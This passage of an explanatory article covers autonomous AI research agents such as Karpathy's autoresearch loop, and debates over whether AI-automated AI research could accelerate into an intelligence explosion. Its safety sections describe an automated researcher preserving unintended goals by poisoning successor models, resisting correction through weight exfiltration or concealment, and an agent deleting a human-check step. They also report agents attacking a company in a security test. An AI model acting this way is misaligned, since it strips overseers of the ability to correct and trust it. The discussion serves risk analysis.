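# AI systems that run experiments unsupervised and keep learning: capabilities and safety

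## How an AI agent runs experiments on its own

Autonomous research agents are AI systems that run experiments with little or no human involvement between experiments. Most use a large language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text to produce text, including computer code. Developers turn the model into an agent by connecting it to tools, such as a code runner or laboratory equipment, and letting it take many steps towards a goal. The most common kind in this field is the coding agent, which Simon Willison (2026), in *257 posts tagged “coding-agents”*, defines as a system where a language model writes code that tools then run or test, in a loop.

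An AI agent can work for hours or days without anyone reviewing its steps before they take effect, which is what "unsupervised run" means here. Some systems also keep what they learn, either in saved notes or in the model's weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine how the model behaves), so their abilities may grow after the last safety test.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who later led AI work at Tesla, released the field's best-known example, *autoresearch*, in March 2026. The program is small enough to describe almost completely, and programmers now use its name, or "the Karpathy loop", for the general pattern.

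### The experiment loop

In an experiment loop, the agent proposes a change, tests it, gets a score, keeps or discards the change, records what happened, and starts again. A scorer, which may be a program, a physical measurement or a proof checker, produces the score and determines whether a result counts as success.

Karpathy applied the loop to training a small language model on a single graphics processor (GPU). His setup has three main files. The first prepares the training data and contains the scorer, and it stays fixed. The second, train.py, contains the model's architecture and training procedure, and the agent may change anything in it. The third, program.md, is a charter in plain English that the human writes and revises. The model and training procedure fill only 630 lines of Python (Kahn, 2026, *'The Karpathy Loop'*, Fortune), while the training code of a leading commercial model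 is orders of magnitude longer.

The score is "validation bits per byte", the average number of bits that the trained model would need to encode each byte of text it has not trained on:

val_bpb = (1/B) × Σ −log₂ p(token | preceding tokens)

Here B is the number of bytes in the text, and p is the probability that the model gives to each successive token (a word or piece of a word). A better model gives the actual text a higher probability, so its score is lower. Dividing by B keeps scores comparable between models that split text into tokens of different sizes.

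Every training run lasts five minutes, whatever the agent has changed. A larger model completes fewer training steps in that time, so size alone brings no advantage. The fixed limit makes experiments on one machine directly comparable, but not experiments on different machines, as Karpathy acknowledges. There is also a risk that a change that helps in the first five minutes won't help in a training run that lasts for hours.

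The charter sets out the cycle in detail. In a version of *autoresearch* that one user adapted for Apple computers, it runs roughly like this:

1. The agent checks the current state of the code, picks an idea and edits train.py. It saves the edit as a commit, a snapshot in the version-control program Git.
2. It launches the training script and sends the output to a log file. Otherwise the output would flood the model's context, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. If a run exceeds ten minutes, the agent kills it and treats it as a failure.
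3. It reads the score. If there is no score, the script has crashed, and the agent looks at the last 50 lines of the log, attempts a repair, and gives up after a few tries.
4. If the change helped, the commit stays and becomes the new starting point. If not, the agent resets the code to where it was.
5. It adds a row to a results file with the commit, the score, the memory use, a status (keep, discard or crash) and a short description of the idea. Git does not track this file, so the record of a failed attempt outlives the reset.

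The agent has some room for judgement when deciding whether to keep a change. Under the charter's "simplicity criterion", an improvement of 0.001 that adds 20 lines of ugly code is probably not worth keeping, while the same improvement from deleting code definitely is.

The instructions also make the run unsupervised by forbidding the agent to pause and ask whether it should continue once the loop has begun, since the human "might be asleep". If it runs out of ideas, it should reread the files, combine earlier near-misses or try something more radical. *Agentic-imodels* (2026), which applies the loop to designing interpretable statistical models, uses almost the same wording in its instructions. Its agents generated about 70 million tokens across the final experiments.

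An agent can miss a fault that occurs between two of its steps. One user, whose account O'Reilly published, left autoresearch running overnight on a rented GPU. The agent ran 40 experiments, kept nine, discarded 28 and lost three to crashes, and it improved the validation loss by 5.9%. But a linter, a program that checks and tidies code automatically, kept changing one learning rate in train.py from 0.5 to 0.3 after the agent had saved the file and before the script ran. The change caused no crashes, and the scores looked plausible. The agent compared Git snapshots but never checked the file that ran, so about four hours of experiments tested a setting it had not chosen. The user discovered this only by reading the logs after the improvements had stopped.

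### Seven hundred experiments in two days

Karpathy estimates that the loop runs about 12 five-minute experiments an hour, or around 100 while the user sleeps. VentureBeat reported that in one overnight run, the agent completed 126 experiments and lowered the score from 0.9979 to 0.9697, a drop of a little under 3%.

The more famous figures come from a two-day run of about 700 attempted changes, about 20 of which were improvements. Kahn and VentureBeat both attribute these figures to Karpathy's posts on X. The practical result appears in the *Leaderboard* of *nanochat*, a larger project of Karpathy's for training small language models on a low budget. The project keeps a record called "time to GPT-2", which is how long a machine with eight GPUs needs to train a model that beats OpenAI's 2019 language model GPT-2 on CORE. CORE is a combined score over 22 tests. Karpathy writes that autoresearch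 worked on a 12-layer model and that the changes carried over easily to a 24-layer one. The record fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80, a drop of 11%.

According to those notes, a private version of autoresearch did the work, so the public program is closely related to the system behind the headline but may differ from it in important ways. The count of 700 is also somewhat higher than the 576 that 12 an hour would give over two days. Early crashes or parallel runs could explain the difference. Only about 3% of the changes survived, compared with nine in 40 for the O'Reilly user, but Karpathy had believed the code was already well tuned.

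Some of such a gain may be luck. A user on the project's forum asked whether so many experiments would eventually "spoil" the validation set, the text on which the scorer tests each model. Scores vary slightly between identical runs, so an agent that keeps whatever scores best will sometimes keep a change that only looks better by chance. If 700 changes had no effect and the noise followed a normal distribution, the luckiest would still look about three standard deviations better than the baseline.

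Karpathy's notes allow a partial check of the agent's improvement. Seven identical training runs with the previous record's settings gave CORE scores between 0.251 and 0.268, some below and some above the 0.2565 needed to beat GPT-2. Five runs with the agent's changes averaged 0.269, higher than the best of those seven, even though Karpathy had also cut the training data per parameter by about 8%. The public version of autoresearch does not optimise CORE, and the agent had worked on a smaller model. The improvement therefore looks real, though it applies to one small training program.

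Others soon applied the pattern to other tasks. Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, reported a 19% performance gain on an internal AI model after 37 overnight experiments, according to Kahn. Lütke also achieved 53% faster rendering in Liquid, Shopify's software for generating web pages, from 93 automated commits, according to the O'Reilly account. Willison described a developer whose agent ran 90 experiments to write efficient code for running a large language model on Apple hardware. In each of these tasks, a computer can score the results quickly, which was Karpathy's condition for the method. He said it should work for any measure that is "reasonably efficient to evaluate" or that has a stand-in that is more efficient to evaluate.

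### Is this only automated machine learning?

Critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered part of AutoML (automated machine learning). AutoML also proposes changes, tests and scores them, and repeats. Google, Microsoft and other companies have used it for years to choose a model's architecture and its hyperparameters, which are settings fixed before training starts, such as the learning rate.

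*Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026) gives a notation for comparing search methods. At step t, a rule π(cₜ | Hₜ₋₁) chooses the next configuration cₜ based on the history Hₜ₋₁, which contains all earlier configurations and their results. Random search ignores the history. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to it and tests the configuration that looks most promising. Both select from a space people defined in advance, such as "between 4 and 24 layers". A language-model agent reads the history as text, reasons about it, and can write a change that nobody had listed as an option.

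Whether this helps in practice is a separate matter. Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, tested it on autoresearch itself. They extracted 14 hyperparameters from Karpathy's training file, set a range for each, and gave nine search methods 24 hours of GPU time apiece, with three repetitions. They also tried several language models in the agent's role. Some of their results, as the mean of the best scores (lower is better):

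| Method | What it may change | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Karpathy's starting settings | – | about 0.991 |
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9904 |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 |
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | any training code | 0.9814 |
| Agent with Claude Opus 4.6 | any training code | 0.9770 |
| TPE, a classical method | 14 settings | 0.9768 |
| Centaur with Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 |

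An agent confined to the 14 settings did worse than random search. Letting it edit the code helped considerably, as did using a stronger model, but TPE, which uses past trials to estimate where good configurations lie, still did marginally better. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that language models do not beat the classical methods. That conclusion is fair for the mid-sized Qwen model, whose result the classical methods matched about four times faster. For Opus 4.6, the result seems closer to a draw, because the gap is 0.0002 and the standard deviations over three repetitions are at least ten times as large. Newer models have come out since.

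The study gives less support to the idea that language models learn well from past results. Two methods built on the Qwen model were given the full history of trials but still ran out of GPU memory in 48% and 61% of their trials, about as often as random search (56%). TPE did so in 11%. The best performer, Centaur, addresses this weakness by combining a language model with a classical algorithm called CMA-ES, which keeps a bell-shaped distribution over the settings and shifts it towards those that score well. On 30% of trials, CMA-ES passes its current state to the language model, which may override the proposed settings. CMA-ES then learns from the outcome either way.

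So the critics had a point about tuning, and Karpathy has conceded that the agent falls back on something like tuning unless its instructions are more specific. The comparison also favored older methods, because a working program already existed and the remaining task was largely to choose the numbers in it. Karpathy replied to the critics that an earlier form of AutoML could not compare with a language model "writing arbitrary code, learning from previous experiments". In a second round, after Karpathy pointed the agent to a related project for ideas, it added new architectural components as well as new settings, and the time to GPT-2 fell again, from 1.80 hours to 1.65.

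*Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) gives a clearer example of what writing code adds. The agent started from a placeholder that declined every case and had to build a text-alignment algorithm for Quran recitation data. The winning solution did about ten times better on held-out data than a pipeline people had built by hand over months, and it has replaced that pipeline in production. A tuning method could not have found this solution, because the placeholder had no settings to tune.

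Repetition also improves results, separately from the model's own ability. *AlphaLab* (Hogan, Chen and colleagues at the bank Morgan Stanley, 2026) compared a full research loop with a single attempt by the same model at language-model training, and the loop reached a validation loss 22% lower. However, *Goal-Persistent Coding Agents as Scientific Performance Engineers* (2026) points out that many research systems surround the agent with a purpose-built harness, software that imposes fixed cycles, search trees or specialised roles, which makes the agent's own capability hard to isolate.

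### From Adam to language models

Machines ran the whole experimental cycle well before language models could write code. In 2009 Ross King and colleagues, then at Aberystwyth University, described Adam, a "robot scientist" that formed hypotheses about which yeast genes code for particular enzymes, tested them by growing yeast with laboratory robotics, and interpreted the results. Adam derived its hypotheses from a formal model of yeast metabolism that its builders had supplied. From about 2016, neural architecture search brought a similar cycle to AI research: a program proposed designs for neural networks, trained them, and used their scores to propose others. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* notes that these methods searched over a network's layout without jointly optimising the loss function or the training schedule. Language models made the search less restricted. AlphaEvolve,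 which Google DeepMind presented in 2025, used them to rewrite programs, guided by automatic scorers, and AI Scientist-v2 organised their experiments as a search tree. Autoresearch then simplified the setup enough for one person to start it and leave it running overnight.

### Four dimensions of autonomy

People call all of these systems autonomous, but a system can be very autonomous in one respect and much less so in another. Four aspects of autonomy matter for both capability and safety: how long a run lasts, how closely people supervise it, what the system remembers, and what it can access or change.

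Autoresearch runs can be very long because the loop continues until a human interrupts it. Each experiment takes only minutes, and Git restores the last good version after every failure, so a bad idea in one experiment does little harm to the next. This makes two days of autoresearch much easier for an agent than a single two-day task whose steps build on each other.

No one supervises the agent during a run. Karpathy's setup instructions advise the user to "disable all permissions", which presumably means switching off coding agents' usual requests for approval. People write the charter beforehand and read the log afterward. In nanochat, Karpathy also considers whether an improvement is clear and general enough before merging it into the shared code. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) likewise has no human inside the search loop,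 but it keeps a full record of proposals, edits, measurements and crashes so that people can audit it later.

The agent in autoresearch has a moderate amount of external memory. It saves a results file and a Git history outside its weights and can reread them. Its weights do not change, and each new run begins with an empty results file. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) notes that work on such loops has mostly measured progress within a single research problem, leaving open whether experience carries over from one task to the next. AlphaLab goes further than listing results by building up a lasting "playbook" of knowledge about the field it is working in. Continual learning is lasting improvement from experience after deployment, whether in notes, tools or weights.

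The agent in autoresearch improves a different and much smaller model than the one that drives it, so Kahn stops short of calling the experiment recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does the next round. The charter allows the agent to edit only one file, but this limit is a written instruction. Once the user has switched off approval requests, the agent can run any command its account on the computer permits, and Karpathy mentions that it has internet access. A sandbox, a closed computing environment that keeps an agent's actions from affecting anything outside it, would be a firmer barrier.

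Other systems are designed to have a wider reach. AlphaLab builds its own scorer and then tries to find flaws in it, whereas Karpathy's agent isn't allowed to change its scorer. SynAgent, a system for making new materials, acts through a physical laboratory. Eric Siu, the founder of an advertising agency, proposed running the loop on landing pages and cold emails, scored by the rate of positive replies, so each experiment would involve members of the public. The O'Reilly user had earlier set agents to rewrite other agents' instructions. Thirteen of the 15 sets of instructions seemed improved, but three of those had become subtly worse. In one, the agent had removed a step that asked the user a question, because nothing in the file explained why the step was there. The whole batch took less than an hour, so a short run was enough to remove a human check.

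This raises the questions of what such systems can achieve and whether people can keep them safe when an agent makes hundreds of consecutive decisions with no human watching. Karpathy expects every leading AI company to adopt the method, with swarms of agents tuning small models and promoting the best ideas to larger ones, and calls the remaining work "just engineering". But autoresearch had a five-minute test and a short program to work on, and much of AI research has neither. On safety, *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* asks whether an agent left alone to improve a number will pursue the objective that people intended or the literal one.

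## The case that unsupervised research speeds itself up

Karpathy's agent improved a small model, but the agent itself stayed the same. Some researchers expect much larger gains once an agent's results are used to improve the agent itself. Better agents would make better discoveries, which would produce still better agents, and capability could then grow faster than people can test or control it.

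I. J. Good, chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking team, set out the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better ones, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He added that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

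Good's argument doesn't show that improvements would come faster and faster. Even if each machine can design a better one, progress slows down if every generation is much harder to improve than the last. The process could also begin earlier than in Good's argument, because a machine that is good at AI research could start it without surpassing people at anything else.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson address both points in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. They suppose that AI can do every task in AI research while computer hardware stays fixed. Any further progress must then come from software, which includes a model's architecture, its training methods and data, and the tools around it. If progress still accelerates, a shortage of chips would not prevent an intelligence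 explosion.

### Why machines might do research faster

The largest advantage of AI systems is that they can be copied. Training a model takes far more computation than running it, so the hardware that trained a leading model can then run a great many copies of it. Forethought put the number at probably hundreds of thousands in early 2025, each producing about ten words a second, and expected millions within a few years. By comparison, perhaps hundreds of thousands of people worldwide research AI software, and most of them do not work on the most capable systems.

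Ten million copies of an early automated researcher might do the work of only a few thousand people, because each copy could need thousands of seconds of computing to match one second of an expert's thought. Eth and Davidson expect this computing time to fall soon after full automation, as efficiency improves.

Copies also work without rest. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that about ten thousand agents had worked for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. That is about a hundred years of continuous agent time. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) reports that the agents produced a computer-checked proof that the equations can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force drives the fluid, though mathematicians had not finished reviewing it that month.

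Retained learning matters to the argument because AI systems can share what they learn. A scientist may need years to pass on a skill, but a developer can install improved weights in every copy at once, and agents can exchange saved notes as ordinary files. One copy's discovery, or its record of a failed approach, can help all the others. Without retention, much of this advantage disappears, and a thousand separate autoresearch runs, for example, could all repeat the same failures.

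### When does growth accelerate?

A simple growth model compares this feedback with the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. Let S be the level of software, measured by how much research a fixed amount of hardware can do, and let R be the research effort. Then:

growth rate of S = c × R^λ × S^(−β)

The growth rate is proportional, as in "3% a month". The constant c covers everything that stays fixed, including hardware. The exponent λ describes how well extra effort turns into progress. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the progress, while a lower value accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. The exponent β describes how quickly improvements become harder to find.

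While people do the research, R depends on hiring. Once AI does all of it on fixed hardware, doubling S doubles R, because the same chips do twice as much research. Replacing R with S gives a growth rate proportional to S^(λ−β). Each doubling of S therefore takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

Whether software progress speeds up or slows down depends on the ratio λ/β, which Forethought calls r. r is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and if it is below 1, each takes more. At exactly 1, growth is exponential.

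Forethought works through a slowing case and an accelerating one, both with a first doubling that takes a month. With λ set to 1, their figures correspond to these values of r:

| Doubling | r = 0.7 | r = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 30 days | 30 days |
| Second | 41 days | 19 days |
| Third | 55 days | 12 days |
| Fourth | 74 days | 7.6 days |
| Fifth | 100 days | 4.8 days |
| Total, for a 32-fold gain | 300 days | about 73 days |

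In the slowing case, β is 1/0.7, or about 1.43, so each doubling takes 2^0.43, or 1.35, times as long as the last. In the accelerating case, β is 1/3, so each doubling takes 2^(−0.67), or 0.63, times as long as the last. If that pattern never ended, the doubling times would add up to 81 days, at which point the formula would give infinite progress. This is impossible, so r must eventually fall as software approaches the limits of what the hardware can do. Eth and Davidson see no reason for those limits to lie just above human ability, since humans are probably only the first species clever enough to do science.

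Progress would still be fast in the slowing case. Eth and Davidson very roughly compare its 32-fold gain in ten months to the yearly progress of leading AI systems in early 2025, which came from better software, more hardware and more spending combined. The gain in the slowing case would come from software alone, at a time when AI could already do all AI research. An r below 1 rules out runaway acceleration, but the year could still be very difficult for people.

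The speed depends on λ as well as r. If many agents duplicate each other's work, so that λ is 0.5, an r of 3 gives a multiplier of 0.79 instead of 0.63, and the 81 days become about 145.

### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r from past research by people. If software has improved at a steady rate, r is that rate divided by the growth rate of research effort. For algorithms in general, the median improvement was about 28% a year, while the numbers of programmers and computer science graduates in the United States grew by about 7% a year, which gives an r of 4. Forethought advises taking this figure with "an especially large grain of salt", because the numbers of programmers and graduates are a poor measure of research on algorithms.

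Forethought reports more careful estimates of r by the research group Epoch AI. For image recognition, the median was 1.4, with a 5th-to-95th percentile range of 0.8 to 2.4. The central estimates were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and 3.5 for programs that solve logical satisfiability problems. Preliminary work suggested that r for language models was at least as high as for image recognition.

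Eth and Davidson then adjust for what these figures omit. Gains from fine-tuning and better tools multiply gains from training, and new abilities matter as well as lower costs. Each adjustment could raise r by up to a factor of two, which leads them to a range of about 1 to 4. But some past progress may have depended on the extra computing power researchers gained every year. With hardware fixed, Eth and Davidson's best guess falls to between 0.5 and 2. If λ is 1, each doubling would take twice as long as the last when r is 0.5, and about 70% as long when r is 2.

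So the published estimates do not show whether the true value of r is above or below 1. The adjustments are judgements, and they are as large as the differences they are meant to settle. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* reaches a similar conclusion. Its own estimates for vision, reinforcement learning and language models put a lot of probability on r above 1, but they include values above and below 1, and the data on research inputs and outputs are poor.

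The model also assumes that every discovery helps the researchers immediately. In practice a discovery about training may help only once a company has trained a new model, and the largest training runs take months. Forethought answers that companies could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. A 30-fold gain, for example, could make a training run three times shorter and leave a tenfold gain for training a larger model. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added retraining time to their forecasting model and found that very fast growth became less likely. Continual learning would remove part of this delay, because the agent could improve without waiting for a new model to be trained.

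### Has the feedback begun?

The best-known forecast of such a feedback loop is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario with one ending in which companies race ahead and another in which they slow down. The authors chose 2027 as the single most likely year for AI to match top human experts, but their median dates were somewhat later.

Their forecasts have since moved much later and then much earlier. In December 2025, the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than their earlier model had. By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues judged that actual progress was running at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. Three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. They mean roughly the point at which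 a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had the earliest forecast of the group, giving even odds of reaching that point before 2029.

The main reason for the change was an assessment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3, and they guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

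A doubling of overall progress would require a much larger boost to researchers, according to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment. The calculation goes like this:

1. Capability depends on both software and the computing power used for training. If only software speeds up, it must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress.
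2. Software progress depends on both labour and computing power for experiments. If they matter equally, progress rises only with the square root of labour (a λ of 0.5), so labour must become four to nine times as productive.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months, the boost has to be larger still, perhaps tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly twelvefold boost. Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) within a year.

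There are good reasons to be cautious about this evidence. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. When METR included models from all developers in its trend, the speed-up fell from 1.9 times to 1.4 times. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that Anthropic had strong reasons to give its faster researchers more computing power, and that accounting for this brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. Lifland and colleagues admit that even their most aggressive forecast in August gave less than a 4% chance of such a large boost from AI by November, and they have no firm explanation for the miss.

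Even a real doubling of speed would not show that r is above 1, because better tools could raise the pace once and leave it there, or raise it temporarily before progress gradually slowed again. Evidence of runaway acceleration would be doubling times that keep shrinking while hardware stays roughly constant. A single year of growth with expanding data centres can't provide that.

People are also still involved in the research. OpenAI said that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). But more than half of the successful agent tasks that took four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and people still chose the research priorities. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

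### From fast growth to loss of control

Rapid progress could be very good for people if the systems remained safe. The argument for catastrophe therefore needs several more premises.

One risk is that a system will become more capable than it was when last tested for safety. Tests take time, and a system that improves during testing will differ somewhat from the one the testers examined. In the accelerating case above, a two-week evaluation that began at the start of the third doubling would finish during the fourth. This matters only if the developer keeps improving or using the system while waiting for the results. Continual learning makes that more likely, because no new release prompts another test.

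Tests may already be falling behind AI capabilities. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

The argument also depends on errors and bad goals passing from one generation to the next. An automated researcher may write the training code, choose the data and build the tests for its successor. If it has a goal its developers did not intend, it could deliberately preserve that goal, which Forethought calls "poisoning" later AI development. A mistake, such as the altered learning rate that spoiled four hours of one user's autoresearch run, could spread in the same way. Copies of a model share the same weights and may miss the same errors, so asking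 one copy to check another offers limited protection.

This can happen only if a serious flaw exists, the tests miss it, and it survives repeated redesign, none of which is certain. Lifland and colleagues believe that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, or make it reliably pursue the goals people intend. OpenAI is more hopeful about the method but concedes that it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way to aligned, full RSI" (recursive self-improvement).

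Automated researchers could work on safety too, and some people hope they will find better ways to align AI. The pessimistic case therefore holds only if capability research gains more from automation than safety research does. There is some reason to expect this, because automated experiments work best with a quick and reliable way to score results. A program can measure a model's prediction error in seconds, but nobody has an equally good measure of whether a model's goals are acceptable.

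People would also have to run out of time to react. Gusev and Bernal Neira gave swarms of ordinary coding agents a scope, access to papers and an instruction not to stop. Within weeks the agents produced research notes, draft papers and proofs that the two researchers estimate they would need months to review. They found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, so the difficulty was the amount there was to review. Computers can check formal proofs, which eases the problem in mathematics, but most decisions about AI training have no proof to check. Agents can also do harm before anyone intervenes, as when agents in an OpenAI security test attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

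Governments might react too late if they monitor mainly computing hardware. Many proposed rules track chips or apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Forethought points out that software improvements alone could make such rules outdated very quickly.

People would lose control only if a system had bad goals and could resist correction, for instance by copying its weights to computers outside the company or by hiding what it was doing. Eth and Davidson recommend that security be strong enough to withstand such attempts before AI takes over AI research.

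The remaining premise is that nobody deliberately slows the process. The November forecast of a superhuman researcher in 2027 explicitly assumes this. Eth and Davidson think people might react as they did to COVID, tightening restrictions when growth looked alarming and relaxing them when it slowed. That could keep progress close to a steady exponential even with an r above 1, but only if people noticed the acceleration early enough to respond.

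## The case that experiments and judgement stay the limit

Besides labour, research needs computing power to run experiments, feedback on whether ideas work, and judgement about which questions deserve the effort. The argument for runaway acceleration assumes that more AI labour turns into more research. If the other inputs stay scarce, longer unsupervised runs will still produce useful results, but progress will be gradual.

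### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made the best-known case for gradual progress in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are, meaning that it may transform society, but only as fast as people and organisations can change. They reject the common picture of AI as something like a separate species.

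In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan divides the process into stages. Inventors create a method, such as the language model. Companies build products on it, such as a code editor, and users then adapt their work to the products. Developers learn much of what they need to know only in the later stages, so slow adoption also slows innovation. This is partly why self-driving cars took decades. Autoresearch avoids the problem because its test takes five minutes, but to learn whether a model helps doctors, a company has to put it in a hospital and wait. Physical experiments can be just as slow.

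The position has since become conditional. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a conference keynote from July, Narayanan (2026) says the framework is correct "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern. This condition allows for the main objection from the *AI 2027* team. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts a self-improvement loop within two to ten years and argues that it would make the supposed limits irrelevant. In November, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) kept the central thesis that human and organisational change sets the pace. It also announced a research organisation whose subjects include the prospects of recursive self-improvement.

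Slow adoption by hospitals does little to hold back an AI company that is improving its own research tools. Only limits within AI research itself could prevent an explosion there.

### How scarce computing power caps research

A company can run a million copies of an automated researcher, but they all have to share its chips for their experiments. Economists often combine the two inputs like this:

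R = [αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here R is effective research effort, K is computing power for experiments, and L is human or AI research labour. The weight α sets the relative importance of computing power, and ρ measures how easily one input can replace the other. When ρ = 1, they are interchangeable. When ρ is below zero, research needs both, and a shortage of one caps R no matter how much of the other is available.

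With α = 0.5 and ρ = −1, the formula simplifies to R = 2KL/(K + L). If K and L both start at 1, R is also 1. Ten times the labour raises R to 20/11, or about 1.82. As L grows without limit, L/(K + L) approaches 1 and R approaches 2K. With K still at 1, unlimited labour therefore only doubles output.

For any negative ρ the ceiling is α^(1/ρ) × K, which changes a great deal with ρ. The table shows research effort for three values, with α at 0.5 and K fixed at 1:

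| Research labour | ρ = −1 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.40 | 1.47 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 2.77 | 4.6 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 5.99 | 35 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 32 | no ceiling |

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses ρ = −0.2 and finds that unlimited AI labour would speed up software progress about 30 times. So a person can accept that computing power is a bottleneck and still expect progress to become much faster before a lack of computing power stops it from accelerating further.

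At ρ = 0 there is no ceiling, but fixed hardware still weakens the feedback. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* estimates that about two-thirds of the effect of research inputs comes from computing power. This would cut r, the measure of returns to research, to a third of its estimated value and put all of the article's central estimates of r below 1.

The world's stock of AI chips is growing about 3.3-fold a year, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). Even a field limited entirely by computing power could therefore move quickly by ordinary standards. It would slow if the supply of chips slowed, and local opposition helped to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

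### Can labour replace computing power?

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well one input replaces the other in AI research by estimating the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1−ρ). A σ below 1 means there is a ceiling, and they show that a high r is then no longer enough. Progress on fixed hardware accelerates only if each discovery makes the next one easier, but in that case a constant number of human researchers could have set off an explosion without any AI, which they find implausible.

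Their method relies on computing power having become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. A company that can easily substitute computing power for researchers should respond by buying far more computing power per employee. σ is the percentage change in computing power per employee for each 1% change in relative price. They gathered headcounts, wages, chip rental prices and training computation for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. This gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

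Whitfill and Wu's first estimate of σ was 2.58, which corresponds to a ρ of 0.61 and no ceiling. But experiments may need to grow along with the leading models, so they replaced raw computing power with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could afford, and σ fell to −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without more large experiments. The two estimates differ because a unit of computation became cheaper, while the price of a frontier-sized experiment rose faster than wages.

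The second estimate stayed near or below zero in every check. The first was less stable, falling to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards and to 0.89 with a different calculation of computing prices. Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is on the other side of the threshold.

The data don't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always one-third of training computing, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of frontier experiments constant, and they admit that the second estimate could be "badly wrong" if the ratio changed. Epoch AI later estimated that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 and final training runs 10%. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, now call the 2025 findings inconclusive.

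In a September 2026 paper, Cunningham and colleagues ask whether better AI raises research productivity enough to sustain acceleration. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale, and set r to 1. On these assumptions, each extra point on the index must make research at least 15% more productive to sustain acceleration. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Even if Anthropic's engineers became four times as productive over that period, which Cunningham and colleagues doubt, the gain was only about 9% per point.

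So the feedback was probably too weak to sustain itself, but Cunningham and colleagues believe it is getting stronger and don't rule out acceleration soon. The threshold is also sensitive to r, and would fall to about 10% if r were 1.5. And the calculation predates the roughly twelvefold boost that Anthropic's staff now report informally.

### Work that resists automation

Computing power is not the only possible bottleneck. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a 2026 post on Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, applies Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a fraction p of the work becomes s times faster, the whole becomes

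1/[(1−p) + p/s]

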